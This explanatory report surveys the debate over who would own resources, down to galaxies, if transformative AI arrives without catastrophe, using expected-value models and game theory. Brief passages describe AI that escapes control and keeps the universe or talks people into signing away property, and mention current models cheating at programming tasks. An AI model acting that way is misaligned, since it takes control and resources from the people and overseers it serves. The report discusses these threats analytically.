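# Who gets what after transformative AI, if catastrophe is avoided

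## What is the question, and how did the argument over it begin?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Most writing on its long-run effects is about the danger that it might kill everyone or permanently take control away from humans. A smaller and newer literature is about what follows if neither happens. Machines could then do nearly all work, wealth could grow to many times its present size, and people would have to settle who gets what by law, bargaining or force. Some writers think this question deserves serious attention today, while others think it is a waste of time or even harmful.

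The question assumes that transformative AI arrives and catastrophe does not, an assumption this report calls the hypothetical. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. This definition includes the future described in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, in which humanity survives and lives as well as rather meagre resources allow, while AI systems keep almost everything else. People in that future might be healthier and more comfortable than anyone alive now, but the hypothetical excludes it because they could never obtain a larger part of what exists or a say in its use.

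Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Whether humans keep control of such a system depends on alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue the aims people want it to. An AI has intent alignment if it reliably tries to do what a particular person, group or written specification asks, and ethical alignment if it acts on a general sense of what is good, regardless of who gives the orders.

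The kind of alignment affects how wealth is divided. Under intent alignment, whoever gives the orders or writes the specification can distribute resources as they like, and may well favour existing owners. An ethically aligned AI might have no reason to preserve the fortunes people already held when it arrived.

### From company shares to galaxies

Resources are anything people can use and divide: capital, computing power, energy and matter, on Earth and in space. Owning shares today could lead to owning a galaxy through a series of ordinary steps, though some participants in the debate treat the idea as a joke. A share in an AI company is a claim on part of its profits. If AI and robots replace most workers, the income that firms now pay as wages would go to whoever owns the machines. Economists call the owners' part of national income the capital share, and full automation would push it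 towards 100%. Owners could then invest their income in more data centres, power stations and robot factories, which need land, energy and raw materials that are limited on Earth.

The next supply is in space. *All possible views about humanity's future are wild* sketches how people might get at it: spacecraft mine materials, build robots and computers on other planets, and set up long-lasting settlements powered by starlight. *Eternity in six hours* covers expansion from one galaxy to others. It concludes that a civilisation already spread across many stars could launch a colonisation of the entire reachable universe with modest amounts of energy. The reachable universe is the galaxies that a probe leaving now could ever reach; the accelerating expansion of space carries everything else away too fast to catch. The paper is about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign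 of alien life, and offers no theory of who would own anything. It matters to the argument over division because it gives a reason to count distant galaxies as resources.

Space also raises the stakes of getting the division wrong, because the result could be locked in, meaning that nobody could in practice undo it. According to *All possible views about humanity's future are wild*, whoever runs the expansion might be able to determine who governs the settlements and by what values, in a way that stays stable for many billions of years. Ordinary inequality has never been that stable, since wars, revolutions, new industries and spendthrift heirs have repeatedly broken up large fortunes.

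### How the argument began

The present debate began fairly clearly on 28 December 2024, when L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, disputed the common claim that money would stop mattering after AGI. Rudolf Laine, who writes under that name, used "capital" to mean both money and physical things such as factories and data centres, and he later added a note because many readers had thought he meant only money. His main point was political. He argued that societies look after their people partly because they need their labour, so AI that replaces labour weakens that incentive. It also makes those who already hold power more effective and harder to dislodge.

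Readers took up a simpler economic point. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, set it out in an early reply, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. After full automation, nobody can rise by working or by founding a company, since AI does both better. Everyone has access to roughly equal AI investment advice, so everyone earns the same return and fortunes keep their relative sizes. For example, if one family owns a hundred times as much as another when wages stop, and both fortunes double every year, both families soon live in unheard-of luxury, but the first still owns a hundred times as much.

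The idea of buying galaxies came up early in the debate. In the comments on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, one reader observed that saving money makes sense for people who always want more influence over the future and do not expect those in power to share their aims. The reader gave galaxies as an example of what the money might buy. The Currency's *The connections that turned a precocious teen into the fallen Nostradamus* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher turned investor, was telling friends at San Francisco parties that he planned to buy galaxies, and that some of them wondered whether he meant a type of private plane.

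Meanwhile the worry became known by a slogan, the "permanent underclass", meaning people who could never improve their relative position once labour had lost its market value. It came with advice to get rich in the few years left. Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?* credits an article by Kyle Chayka in *The New Yorker* with spreading the phrase beyond Silicon Valley. Pulsar sells social-media analysis and used its own automated research tool, so its account of how the phrase spread is suggestive at best. The slogan is looser than the argument behind it, because people whose relative position is fixed could still be enormously wealthy in absolute terms, which is not what most people picture when they hear "underclass".

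On 29 December 2025, a year after Laine's essay, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast interviewer Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The French economist Thomas Piketty had argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit unless shocks or heavy redistribution interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about a future in which AI can fully replace labour. Without a steep worldwide tax on capital, they expect nearly everything to end up belonging to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs.

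Replies came within weeks. Alexander wrote *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* and named the essays by Laine and by Trammell and Patel among the inspirations for the slogan. He thought the slogan frightened well-off residents of Silicon Valley who feared ending up merely well-off. He described the outcomes in which a few oligarchs capture everything as a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and plenty for all, and joked that even in those outcomes the unlucky would own a terraformed moon.

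Another reply, *Dos Capital*, examined the argument's premises instead. Trammell and Patel had stated some of them, such as high returns on capital, machines that replace all labour, and governments that refrain indefinitely from much progressive redistribution. Their argument also requires, though they had not said so, that humans continue to exist and thrive, remain the main holders of capital, and be able to make sensible investment decisions in a world of minds much stronger than their own. It also requires everyone to respect private property claims for ever, at any scale, even claims to galaxies.

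### The charge of poor imagination

Simon Lermen, who thinks building superintelligence would probably lead to extinction, responded more harshly in early 2026. He attributed the idea that shares in OpenAI will one day buy moons and galaxies to "a huge lack of imagination". He wrote that people who hold this view, among whom he named Patel, Aschenbrenner and "perhaps" Alexander, picture "the current system, but bigger", with shareholders owning the cosmos. He argued that property depends on power, and that superintelligence would upend whatever power now upholds it.

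A commenter agreed that, on the present course, superintelligent systems will probably ignore humanity's future largely or completely, but disagreed that the remaining possibilities are meaningless as a category. The commenter also argued that being interested in them is not a sign of ignorance or a failure of imagination. On this view, one can coherently describe and reason about a world with superintelligence in which humans keep a large part of the future. Many coherent futures will never happen, so the reply does not rebut the charge of improbability. It does answer the charge Lermen actually made, since a person can vividly imagine a strange future and still think it unlikely.

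The commenter's second claim was that how resources are divided matters within the hypothetical. The accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much matter anyone can ever gather, so different uses of matter will eventually compete, even though growth looks unbounded at present and more for one person need not yet mean less for another. For example, people could run a great many computations in parallel and exhaust the supply of useful energy fairly early, or they could stockpile matter so that fewer things survive into a much more distant future, long after clusters of galaxies have lost contact with one another. The same matter cannot serve both plans, and people will disagree about which is better, so something has to determine whose plan gets which matter.

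Third, the commenter defended galaxy-sized holdings for individuals as a reasonable way to picture a good outcome. There are billions of reachable galaxies and billions of people, so an even split would give each person a holding of roughly that size. People will also come to value different things, and having their own share gives them the freedom to pursue those things. But the commenter thought that some limits on what owners may do with a galaxy would probably make sense, and that shares in future computing power might be a better unit than galaxies as physical objects. The commenter also said that AI company stock "might not survive" as the basis for dividing the universe's wealth.

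With that last reservation, the commenter abandoned the claim Lermen was attacking. Lermen answered that he was addressing people who believe that today's distribution of wealth and AI stock will form the basis of the future one, and who think this likely enough to worry about now. He was not arguing against the different, weaker idea that there might be some division of wealth in the future. The commenter replied that much of Lermen's post nevertheless argued against the hypothetical rather than the claim made within it.

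The commenter was right, and because the confusion is common, this report uses two separate terms. The "hypothetical" is the assumption that transformative AI arrives and humans avoid catastrophe, so that they may have vast resources to divide. The "shareholding claim" is that, under that assumption, the wealth and AI shares people hold today will decide who gets what. Lermen's remarks on extinction concern the hypothetical, because if they are correct, humans won't divide anything. His remarks on power and property mainly concern the shareholding claim, and someone who expects humanity to flourish could accept all of them.

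The premises that *Dos Capital* lists divide in the same way. The hypothetical includes the premise that humans go on existing and thriving. Only the shareholding claim also requires that governments never redistribute much and that everyone respects property claims without limit. For example, a settlement could give every living person an equal allotment of future computing power, regardless of what they owned before. This would satisfy the hypothetical, but an early investor in OpenAI would get exactly as much as a farmer who never bought a share.

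It is less clear than Lermen's post suggests how many people hold the shareholding claim in the form he attacked. Trammell and Patel did not predict when AGI will arrive, made their conclusion conditional on governments not redistributing, and devoted much of their essay to ways of taxing capital that would prevent that outcome. But they also told readers who want a non-negligible share of the future to start accumulating capital as early as possible and to get into private AI firms, which is much closer to what Lermen described. Aschenbrenner's dinner-party plans fit the description well, but Alexander's view hardly fits it at all. Lermen conceded in a footnote that Alexander treats the scenario as unlikely, and when Alexander joined the discussion, he defended it only as one possibility among many.

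The debate has since turned to what ought to happen. On 9 June 2026, Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sorted the main proposals for sharing the gains of AGI with everyone. Such proposals make sense only if today's holdings need not determine who gets what. A month later, the shareholding claim reappeared in a hopeful scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* describes an epilogue in which the distribution of wealth before AGI becomes permanent rights over cosmic resources. In that description, some people buy up other people's galaxies, and a permanent underclass, rich by the standards of 2026, is tolerable because the result is otherwise wonderful. The critic would be grateful for a future that good, placing it around the 95th to 99th percentile of what to expect, and objects only to accepting its permanent inequality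 as a default.

### The objections

People raise several objections to having this debate at all, often together, though the objections are separate and some are in tension. One is that the hypothetical is too unlikely to be worth considering, because superintelligence will probably kill or sideline us. Another is that humans may survive but property will not, so nobody's shares will count for anything. A third, illustrated by Alexander's moon, is that if the poorest person alive owns a world, it hardly matters that somebody else owns more. This third objection assumes the hypothetical is true, so the first cannot be used to support it.

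Another objection is that the question can wait, because nobody is about to settle another galaxy, and later generations or superintelligent advisers will be better placed to decide how to share galaxies. The last objection is that discussing the question does harm. Lermen thought it irresponsible to offer galaxies as a prize, because doing so draws money and talent into building a technology that he expects to kill the people tempted by the prize.

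## Why reason about a good outcome that may be unlikely?

Lermen's warning about extinction bears on how likely the hypothetical is, but not on what would or should happen if it came true. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that he will need anti-rejection drugs for life if his transplant succeeds. A friend who replies that such transplants usually fail may be right, but she hasn't disagreed with the surgeon about the drugs.

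Conditional probability makes the difference exact. The probability of B given A is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of A. Say someone thinks there is a 10% chance that humans survive with vast resources to divide, and a 70% chance that governments would then share them equally. The chance of both is 7%. If Lermen persuades this person that the 10% should be 1%, the chance of both falls to 0.7%, but the 70% does not change. To lower the 70%, he would need a reason to think governments would be less likely to share equally in that case.

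Improbability does matter to a different claim, that people should spend time on the question now. Lermen also objected to this claim, and he has a good point, because a conditional statement can be true and still not deserve attention. A rough measure of how much attention a question deserves is the probability that it will arise, times the stakes if it does, times how much effort today can change the result. Households insure against fires that will probably never happen, because a fire would ruin them and insurance helps. Nobody insures against the Sun exploding, although the loss would be far greater, because no policy could pay out.

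### Survival and the value of what follows

In *Introducing Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025), a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, applies this kind of reasoning to the long-run future. He treats the expected value of the future as the chance that humanity survives this century multiplied by the value of the future if it does.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) assigns a value of 1 to the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of what a person thinks might happen. It defines survival as reaching 2100 without anything having all but guaranteed a future whose value is within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. This is close to avoiding catastrophe in the sense used so far, but it also covers dangers unrelated to AI, such as engineered pandemics. The model treats the risk of extinction in later centuries as a constant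 that reduces the value of both kinds of work equally.

MacAskill puts the chance of survival above 80%, and the value of the future given survival below 10% of the best feasible future. At exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value given survival from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

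His conclusion doesn't require such high odds of survival. Suppose the probability of survival is 0.5 and the value of the future given survival is 0.3, so the expected value is 0.15. Doubling the value given survival to 0.6 would add 0.15, as would raising the probability of survival to 1. Someone who thinks humanity has an even chance of destroying itself could therefore still care a great deal about what the survivors do.

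But nobody knows how to double the second number, and the division of resources is only part of what determines it. MacAskill also has in mind the risk of dictatorship, the treatment of digital minds, and the values people end up holding. If a better division could close a tenth of the gap between 0.3 and 1, it would add 0.035 in expectation, still as much as raising the chance of survival from 0.5 to about 0.62. The tenth is only an illustration, and I know of no estimate that supports it or any other figure.

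How valuable the future would be if we survive also depends on a moral judgement. MacAskill thinks a comfortable, peaceful world without today's worst flaws could fall far short of the best achievable future. Someone who thinks such a world is about as good as a future can be might set the value at 0.9. If the probability of survival is 0.5, removing the risk would then add 0.45, while perfecting the futures in which we survive would add only 0.05.

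### What effort can change

Comparing small improvements is more useful than comparing complete solutions, as the calculations so far do, because nobody can deliver a complete solution. The table shows how much a one-percentage-point increase in each number adds to the expected value of the future, under MacAskill's figures, the even-odds example and a pessimist's view.

| Chance of survival | Value given survival | Gain from one more point of survival | Gain from one more point of value | Points of value equal to one point of survival |
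|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.0080 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0030 | 0.0005 | 6 |

In the even-odds case, suppose a year's work by some group could raise either the chance of survival or the value given survival by one point. The group should work on the value. If the same year could raise the value by only a tenth of a point, working on survival would be six times better. For the pessimist in the last row, working on survival would be six times better even if the year's work could raise either one by the same amount. So the model can support either priority, depending on how much a given amount of work achieves.

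MacAskill regards this as the weakest part of his case. Forethought guesses that poor surviving futures are a problem around 100 times larger than not surviving, and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but that progress on it is 10 to 100 times harder. If neglect and difficulty roughly cancel out, as Forethought suggests, the difference in size should make poor futures a much higher priority. Forethought claims only that the two problems are at least in the same range of priority, and that caution seems right given how rough the guesses are.

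There are good reasons to expect slow progress. One company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for alignment research without anyone's permission. But governments would have to agree on rules about who may claim resources in space, often against the interests of those who expect to get there first. However, Forethought points out that a decade ago there was almost nothing useful to fund on AI takeover or engineered pathogens, and its own authors doubted that those problems were tractable. Years of basic research and new organisations changed that.

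In Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato examine another difficulty, which is that the outcome may already be settled even if we don't know what it is. They compare two city councils, each with an even chance of passing a bill. In the first, the members are undecided. In the second, the mayor has already decided and the members will follow him, but outsiders don't know what he decided. Lobbying the members makes sense only at the first council.

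Their model assumes that a unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor wherever they start. Effort that doubles the odds raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 1% chance only to about 2%. If *p* is the true chance of success, a small extra effort raises it in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half and zero when *p* is 0 or 1. Someone unsure of *p* has to average this over the possible values, which gives *m*(1 − *m*) minus the variance of *p*, where *m* is their average estimate. If they are certain that *p* is one half, the result is 0.25. If they think *p* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, *m* is still one half but the result is zero, because the outcome is already fixed.

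Moorhouse and Attubato think the chance of a mostly great future, given survival, is probably close to zero, with perhaps a 10% chance that this probability lies in a middling range. By their estimates, this uncertainty reduces the expected effect of work on such a future by about 60%. It reduces the expected effect of work on survival by less, so survival work looks about twice as good relative to work on a great future as it did before. They find this change surprisingly small given how little anyone knows, and warn against drawing large conclusions from such abstract categories.

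One of their practical rules is that when an outcome depends on the product of two factors, someone working on one factor should usually plan as if the other will turn out well. A plan for dividing resources is useful only if humans have resources to divide, so people should design it for that case, even if they expect to die in a catastrophe.

How much anyone can change still depends on particular proposals. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) says that the case "stands or falls" with them and that its own ideas are not deeply vetted. One idea is to add a clause to new space laws that would make any claim to resources beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. A campaigner might get such a clause adopted with little effort, since few people care about the issue yet. It is much less certain that a superintelligent AI, or the people controlling it, would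 take any notice of the clause.

### How likely are the possible outcomes?

A commenter on Lermen's post (not the one who defended galaxy-sized holdings) roughly estimated a more than 90% chance that a superintelligence would ignore property rights and instead pursue its own aims, act on some version of the values of humanity or a group of people, or obey a single person. For the remaining probability, the commenter imagined a company's board jointly controlling the AI and giving each member a region of space. The commenter thought a division among all the company's shareholders was even less likely, at about 1–2% overall.

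These are guesses made in conversation, and they are not quite consistent. The first figure left less than 10% for the remaining outcomes, but a later comment by the same person left about 20%. The guesses are still useful, because they show that someone could accept the commenter's 90% and still think the hypothetical quite likely. Of the three kinds of outcome in the 90%, only an AI with aims of its own clearly rules out the hypothetical. If the AI obeys one person or acts for everyone's good, humans may survive with enormous resources, which somebody then has to distribute.

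The commenter gave no separate figure for catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe were 50%, a 1–2% overall chance of division among shareholders would become 2–4% given that catastrophe is avoided. The shareholding claim would then be improbable even assuming humanity survives, mainly because there are many other ways to divide things.

Alexander's "tiny shoreline" in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* sounds like a similar estimate, but he gave no number, and it covers only capture by oligarchs. In his replies to Lermen, he saw a strong possibility that AI would follow its developer's published rules and that money could stay valuable. In that case, people would also have a division of wealth to argue about on what he called the continent of plenty. He also wrote in *Open Thread 415* that coups by AI executives, rule by a tiny number of people and the gradual loss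 of human influence are "serious concerns", so the shoreline may be wider than his joke implied.

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary widely. MacAskill's August 2025 post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites estimates for human extinction of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for all existential risks this century. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, one reader replied that no estimate below 10% for disaster from advanced AI holds up under detailed examination. Lermen, answering a reader, called death from superintelligence "basically guaranteed".

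These numbers measure different things. The two lowest count only extinction, so they leave out permanent loss of control. All three figures MacAskill cites cover every cause, and none is conditional on superintelligence arriving. A forecaster who thinks it may not arrive this century could give a low overall figure but a much higher one conditional on its arrival. The low figures are therefore weak evidence that catastrophe is likely to be avoided once transformative AI is here. Nothing in the record comes close to establishing Lermen's near-certainty either.

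### Doom or utopia

Some people accept the arithmetic but still think the division of resources can be ignored, because they expect the future to be either superb or worthless, depending only on whether humanity avoids catastrophe. *Charting the precipice* sets out the reasoning. An aligned AI would not threaten humanity, would deal with the other great threats and would let civilisation spread beyond Earth, putting humanity on course for a vast and overwhelmingly valuable future. Without aligned AI, humanity probably dies out or permanently loses its potential.

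The argument is too quick to infer a valuable future from alignment. If AI is intent-aligned, the future depends on what the people giving the orders want, and they could want anything from sharing generously to keeping almost everything.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) tests the assumption more carefully. It challenges the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule that people seeking the impartial good should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or extremely good, and if nothing people do can produce any other kind of future. The paper calls this assumption Dichotomy.

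One argument for expecting a good outcome is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it so as not to change his mind. A subtler argument is that people soon run out of ways to spend on themselves, so the very rich might put nearly everything else into doing good. But some would rather build endless temples to their god, and others want to be the richest person alive, which can't be achieved for everybody through growth.

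Another defence is that value has a ceiling, so any happy and peaceful world is already near it. Even then, somebody with a share of the universe might use it to create suffering, and it is hard to believe that badness has a similar limit. The last defence is that the best use of resources is at least a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. Any future that misses the best use would then be nearly worthless.

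The division of resources undermines even that last defence. If people who pursue the best use control 30% of the resources, and everyone else does something harmless but nearly worthless, the future is about 30% as good as it could be. A different division might make that 10% or 60%. I think this is the strongest argument in the paper, although it assumes several owners with different aims who do not later come to agree. Anyone who dismisses the question of division because the future will be all or nothing is already assuming that resources won't be divided among such owners.

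A commenter thought that *Against Maxipok* attacked too strong a version of Dichotomy, one that Bostrom would probably not have supported. The commenter found it more plausible that most things that could permanently move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise be. If that is right, small improvements in the division matter little, but a very bad division would itself be a kind of catastrophe, so people trying to prevent catastrophes would have to think about division too.

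### Should preventing catastrophe come first?

The remaining objection is that effort is scarce. Few people work on any of these problems, and time spent designing a fair division of galaxies could have been spent making AI safe. The design is worthless if humanity dies, and somebody can presumably work on it later if humanity survives. Whether the choice can wait depends partly on lock-in, but the objection has considerable force even if that question is left open.

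Putting all effort into survival can make the expected outcome worse. Forethought gives the example of a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but would make civilisation 5% less valuable forever by restricting freedom and diversity. If a free future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, refusing the government gives an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it gives 0.95. Someone who considered only survival would accept the government, even though refusing it has the higher expected value.

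Work on making a good outcome better has even less support than work on preventing catastrophe. Most people want to live, and governments put a high price on their citizens' safety. Using the US government's figure of about $10 million per life, Forethought calculates that Americans would in principle pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country. Nobody expects them to spend that much, but funding and political attention should grow as the danger becomes more obvious. Hardly anyone feels the same urgency about how people use resources outside the solar system. The two kinds of work also require different skills, so someone who studies property law may have little to offer a team trying to make AI systems safe.

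Another argument is that someone who prevents a catastrophe is more likely to have saved a badly run world than a well-run one. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a value of 19% if it survives, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a value of 1%. The average of the two values is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world they saved is the badly run one, so the expected value is only 1.9%. The rescue would then do about a fifth of the good it first seemed to. These figures are invented, and there are arguments the other way, but the example suggests that people trying to prevent a catastrophe have some reason to care about how the world is run.

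Pessimists have a better reply in *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely*. It accepts that MacAskill's arithmetic could work even with a 99% chance of extinction, if somebody could make the surviving futures at least 100 times better. But if survival is that unlikely, the worlds in which it happens will probably be strange. Perhaps terrorists destroyed the data centres, or civilisation collapsed and most knowledge was lost, or somebody used AI to seize power. Plans that assume today's institutions still exist may be useless in all of these worlds.

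Those worlds would also differ greatly from one another. For example, shifting power from AI companies to governments might improve the future if humanity survived because governments responded wisely to early warnings, but worsen it if humanity survived because governments blundered into a nuclear war that stopped AI development. Whatever saved humanity might also wipe out the effects of earlier policy. According to the essay, survival could instead depend on one small piece of luck, such as the random numbers at the start of an AI's training, in a world that otherwise looks ordinary, but the stranger worlds are probably more common.

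This objection is stronger than the claim that the hypothetical is unlikely, because it affects what people can sensibly conclude once they assume it. Anyone who shares Lermen's reasons for expecting extinction must ask how those reasons could turn out wrong, and who controls the resources depends on the answer. The objection is much weaker for someone who, like MacAskill, expects humanity to survive by fairly ordinary means.

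One of Lermen's readers agreed that human existence is fragile but saw this as a reason to plan. A good future will not happen by default, the reader thought, so people who want one have to aim for it step by step. It would be unfortunate to reach that future without having considered what to do next, merely because nobody had expected to get there. NASA had good reason to train astronauts to work on the Moon before anyone knew that a landing would succeed.

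NASA knew roughly what the astronauts would find when they opened the hatch. People planning for life after superintelligence know much less about what to expect, so they should prefer ideas that would be useful in several of the ways humanity might survive. A detailed tax on AI shares would work only if a government could collect it and the stock market still mattered. The principle that every living person should receive some share of whatever is left to divide could guide a treaty conference, a company board or an AI asked to propose a settlement.

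## Would today's property survive superintelligence, and what would divide resources if it did not?

Owning something means that other people usually treat it as yours and that somebody will step in if they don't. If a stranger moves into an empty house, the owner can show a court the deed, and the court can send officers to remove him. A superintelligent AI, or the people commanding one, might be able to ignore the court and defeat the officers. Everyone's shares and deeds could then become worthless, even if humanity survived.

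### Titles with no power behind them

Lermen gave two examples to support his claim that property depends on power. The Aztecs were enormously rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, so the Spanish took their gold. Lermen also imagined a chief executive who had aligned a superintelligence to himself, and did not expect him to leave if the board told him it had the legal right to remove him.

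He thought that an AI with aims of its own would care just as little about legal papers. It could keep the universe, or give it to less capable creatures who might one day replace it with another AI. Even an AI that followed contracts exactly could talk people into signing everything away. If several such AIs agreed to respect one another's holdings, their agreement would not include humans.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes several people in AI safety who are baffled that anyone expects property rights to last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, compares a human legal title to waving an index card at the sea with "I OWN YOU" written on it in crayon. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that property has not withstood changes of this size in the past. The researcher Jan Kulveit sees the belief as a second stage of wishful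 thinking, in which people who have stopped insisting that their labour will always be valuable insist that their AI shares will be. Mowshowitz agrees with Kulveit, and expects humans to lose their share of capital and military strength, and then their control of the state.

Most of these remarks describe an AI that has escaped human control, so they are relevant to the hypothetical. The boardroom example is a stronger objection to the shareholding claim, because in it humans survive, one of them controls the AI, and the other shareholders get whatever he gives them.

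### How old fortunes shrink

Owners can also lose out even if nobody takes their property. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, points to the landed aristocracy. On the eve of the Industrial Revolution, it owned most of the capital and controlled politics. The new factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, so the aristocracy seemed ideally placed to own the industrial economy too. But within one or two centuries it had become a minor or irrelevant force, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

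Much of the explanation is that the valuable kind of capital changed. Factories earned more than farmland and could expand much faster. Landowners could have protected themselves by investing across the whole economy, but most of the growth went to new firms, many of which funded their expansion from profits and needed little outside money. Even today nobody can buy a stake in every start-up. Superintelligence could create forms of capital that hardly exist yet, perhaps including ownership of minds, and someone with a large holding in a present-day AI company might then fall behind as the landowners did. This is a problem for Alexander's argument that fortunes would keep their relative sizes, because even investors with good advice could not keep up if nobody would sell them the new assets.

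Beren adds that small losses compound. If the original owners lose 1% of the economy's value to newcomers in each round of growth, their share halves after 69 rounds. He thinks incumbents probably kept less than half of the value in the Industrial Revolution and keep less than half today. If the original owners kept half in each round, they would have less than 0.1% after ten rounds. The calculation assumes that each round's new wealth is much larger than the old, so it exaggerates the decline when growth is slower.

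The newcomers in this argument are AIs that trade on their own account. Beren thinks humans might live in great abundance while their share of the economy falls towards zero and AIs come to make the decisions. If humans could never reverse that, it would count as a catastrophe. But human newcomers could dilute today's shareholders in the same way. Humanity would then keep its resources, though these shareholders would own a smaller part of them because they had invested in the wrong companies.

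*Dos Capital* also cites a complaint by the writer Tomas Bjartur that scenarios of lasting private fortunes assume away the dynamics that matter most. One such dynamic is political upheaval. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance in an ordinary year that a coup or revolution overthrows a country's property system. Over a century, the chance is about 39%. If AI packs a century of change into ten years, the country might face the same 39% chance within a decade. AI could also reduce this risk if, as Laine feared, it made people in power harder to remove. But those people would then only have to protect the property they wanted to protect.

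### Could an obedient AI carry the law forward?

In his replies to Lermen, Alexander gave the most concrete account of how property might last. Companies already try to make their AI systems follow a written specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Alexander guessed that later versions would still tell the AI to serve its users well, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board, which would add government members once officials understood the military implications. One might give a good remote worker the same instructions. He doubted that companies would have time to change approach between building an AI that could do a remote worker's job and building a superintelligence.

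Policymakers would then ask obedient superintelligences for advice, and today's institutions would change gradually. Money could keep its value, partly because the people in charge would be rich and partly because nobody would have time to abolish it. A chief executive who wanted the AI to obey only him would have to replace his alignment team with loyal and extremely competent people, retrain every important model over several months, and hope that no colleague told the government.

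Current models do not follow their specifications reliably. One commenter mentioned that they cheat at programming tasks, and Alexander agreed that the method does not fully work yet. He argued only that if humanity survives, somebody will have found a method that works, and that it could well be an improved version of this one. Another commenter suggested that a whole company might serve its own interests at everyone else's expense and might lie about the rules it had given its AI. Colleagues would then have no lone conspirator to stop, so most of the obstacles Alexander described would disappear.

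Lermen also noticed that OpenAI's document tells the model not to enforce the law. An AI could follow that rule and never steal, yet let its users' property be taken by another company's AI. For property to last, governments would therefore need police, armies or AIs that could still defeat anyone who tried to take it.

A group that seizes control also needs some way to divide what it controls. One ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, puts a committee of company and government leaders in charge. A reader thought such a committee would supplant the shareholders, much as industrialists had supplanted the aristocracy. Alexander replied that nobody could take over without help from business and government leaders, some of whom might be among the AI company's biggest shareholders. Such a group might keep using money for some of the same reasons people use it now.

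The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who need to agree often settle on whatever option stands out. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go and wait under the main clock. A company's share register also stands out, since it already lists names and fractions that add up to one, and arguing over any other division could be slow and dangerous. But equal splits among the committee members or among everyone alive stand out too, and a general who owns no shares would have good reason to prefer one of those. People would probably settle on the register only if those with power and those with shares were mostly the same people.

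### Why respect whoever got there first?

The biologist John Maynard Smith's Hawk–Dove game shows how respect for possession can last among animals, which have no laws. In the game, two equally strong animals want the same territory, which is worth 40 points. A Hawk fights until one animal is injured. A Dove makes threatening displays but retreats if attacked. The loser of a fight loses 100 points. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 40 points or losing 100, for an average of −30. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets all 40 points and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves average 20 points each.

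Neither type can take over completely. A single Hawk among Doves would collect 40 per contest while the Doves averaged 20, and a single Dove among Hawks would get 0 while the Hawks averaged −30. With these numbers, the population settles at 40% Hawks, and every animal averages 12.

Maynard Smith then considered a third strategy, which he called Bourgeois, in which an animal fights like a Hawk for a territory it already holds and behaves like a Dove when another animal holds it. The table gives the average score of each strategy on the left against each opponent, assuming an animal is the holder half the time.

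| Strategy | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −30 | 40 | 5 |
| Dove | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Bourgeois | −15 | 30 | 20 |

When all the animals play Bourgeois, they never fight and each averages 20. A lone Hawk among them gets 40 when it arrives first, because the newcomer retreats, but averages −30 when it challenges a holder, so it averages 5 overall. A lone Dove averages 10. Since no animal gains by switching, they keep respecting the first possessor without any police.

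This works only if the harm from losing a fight exceeds the value of the territory. If the territory were worth 200, a Hawk among Bourgeois players would average 125, while the Bourgeois players would average 100 against each other, so respect for possession would break down. A claim to thousands of galaxies might be valuable enough to have the same effect.

In the model, a habit of every holder giving way to every newcomer would also sustain itself, for the same reason. The players need some visible difference between them to settle who fights and who retreats, but the scores don't favour one difference over another. A rule that the person named in the land registry keeps the land could be stable, and so could a rule that whenever a human and an AI want the same thing, the AI gets it.

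### When one side is much stronger

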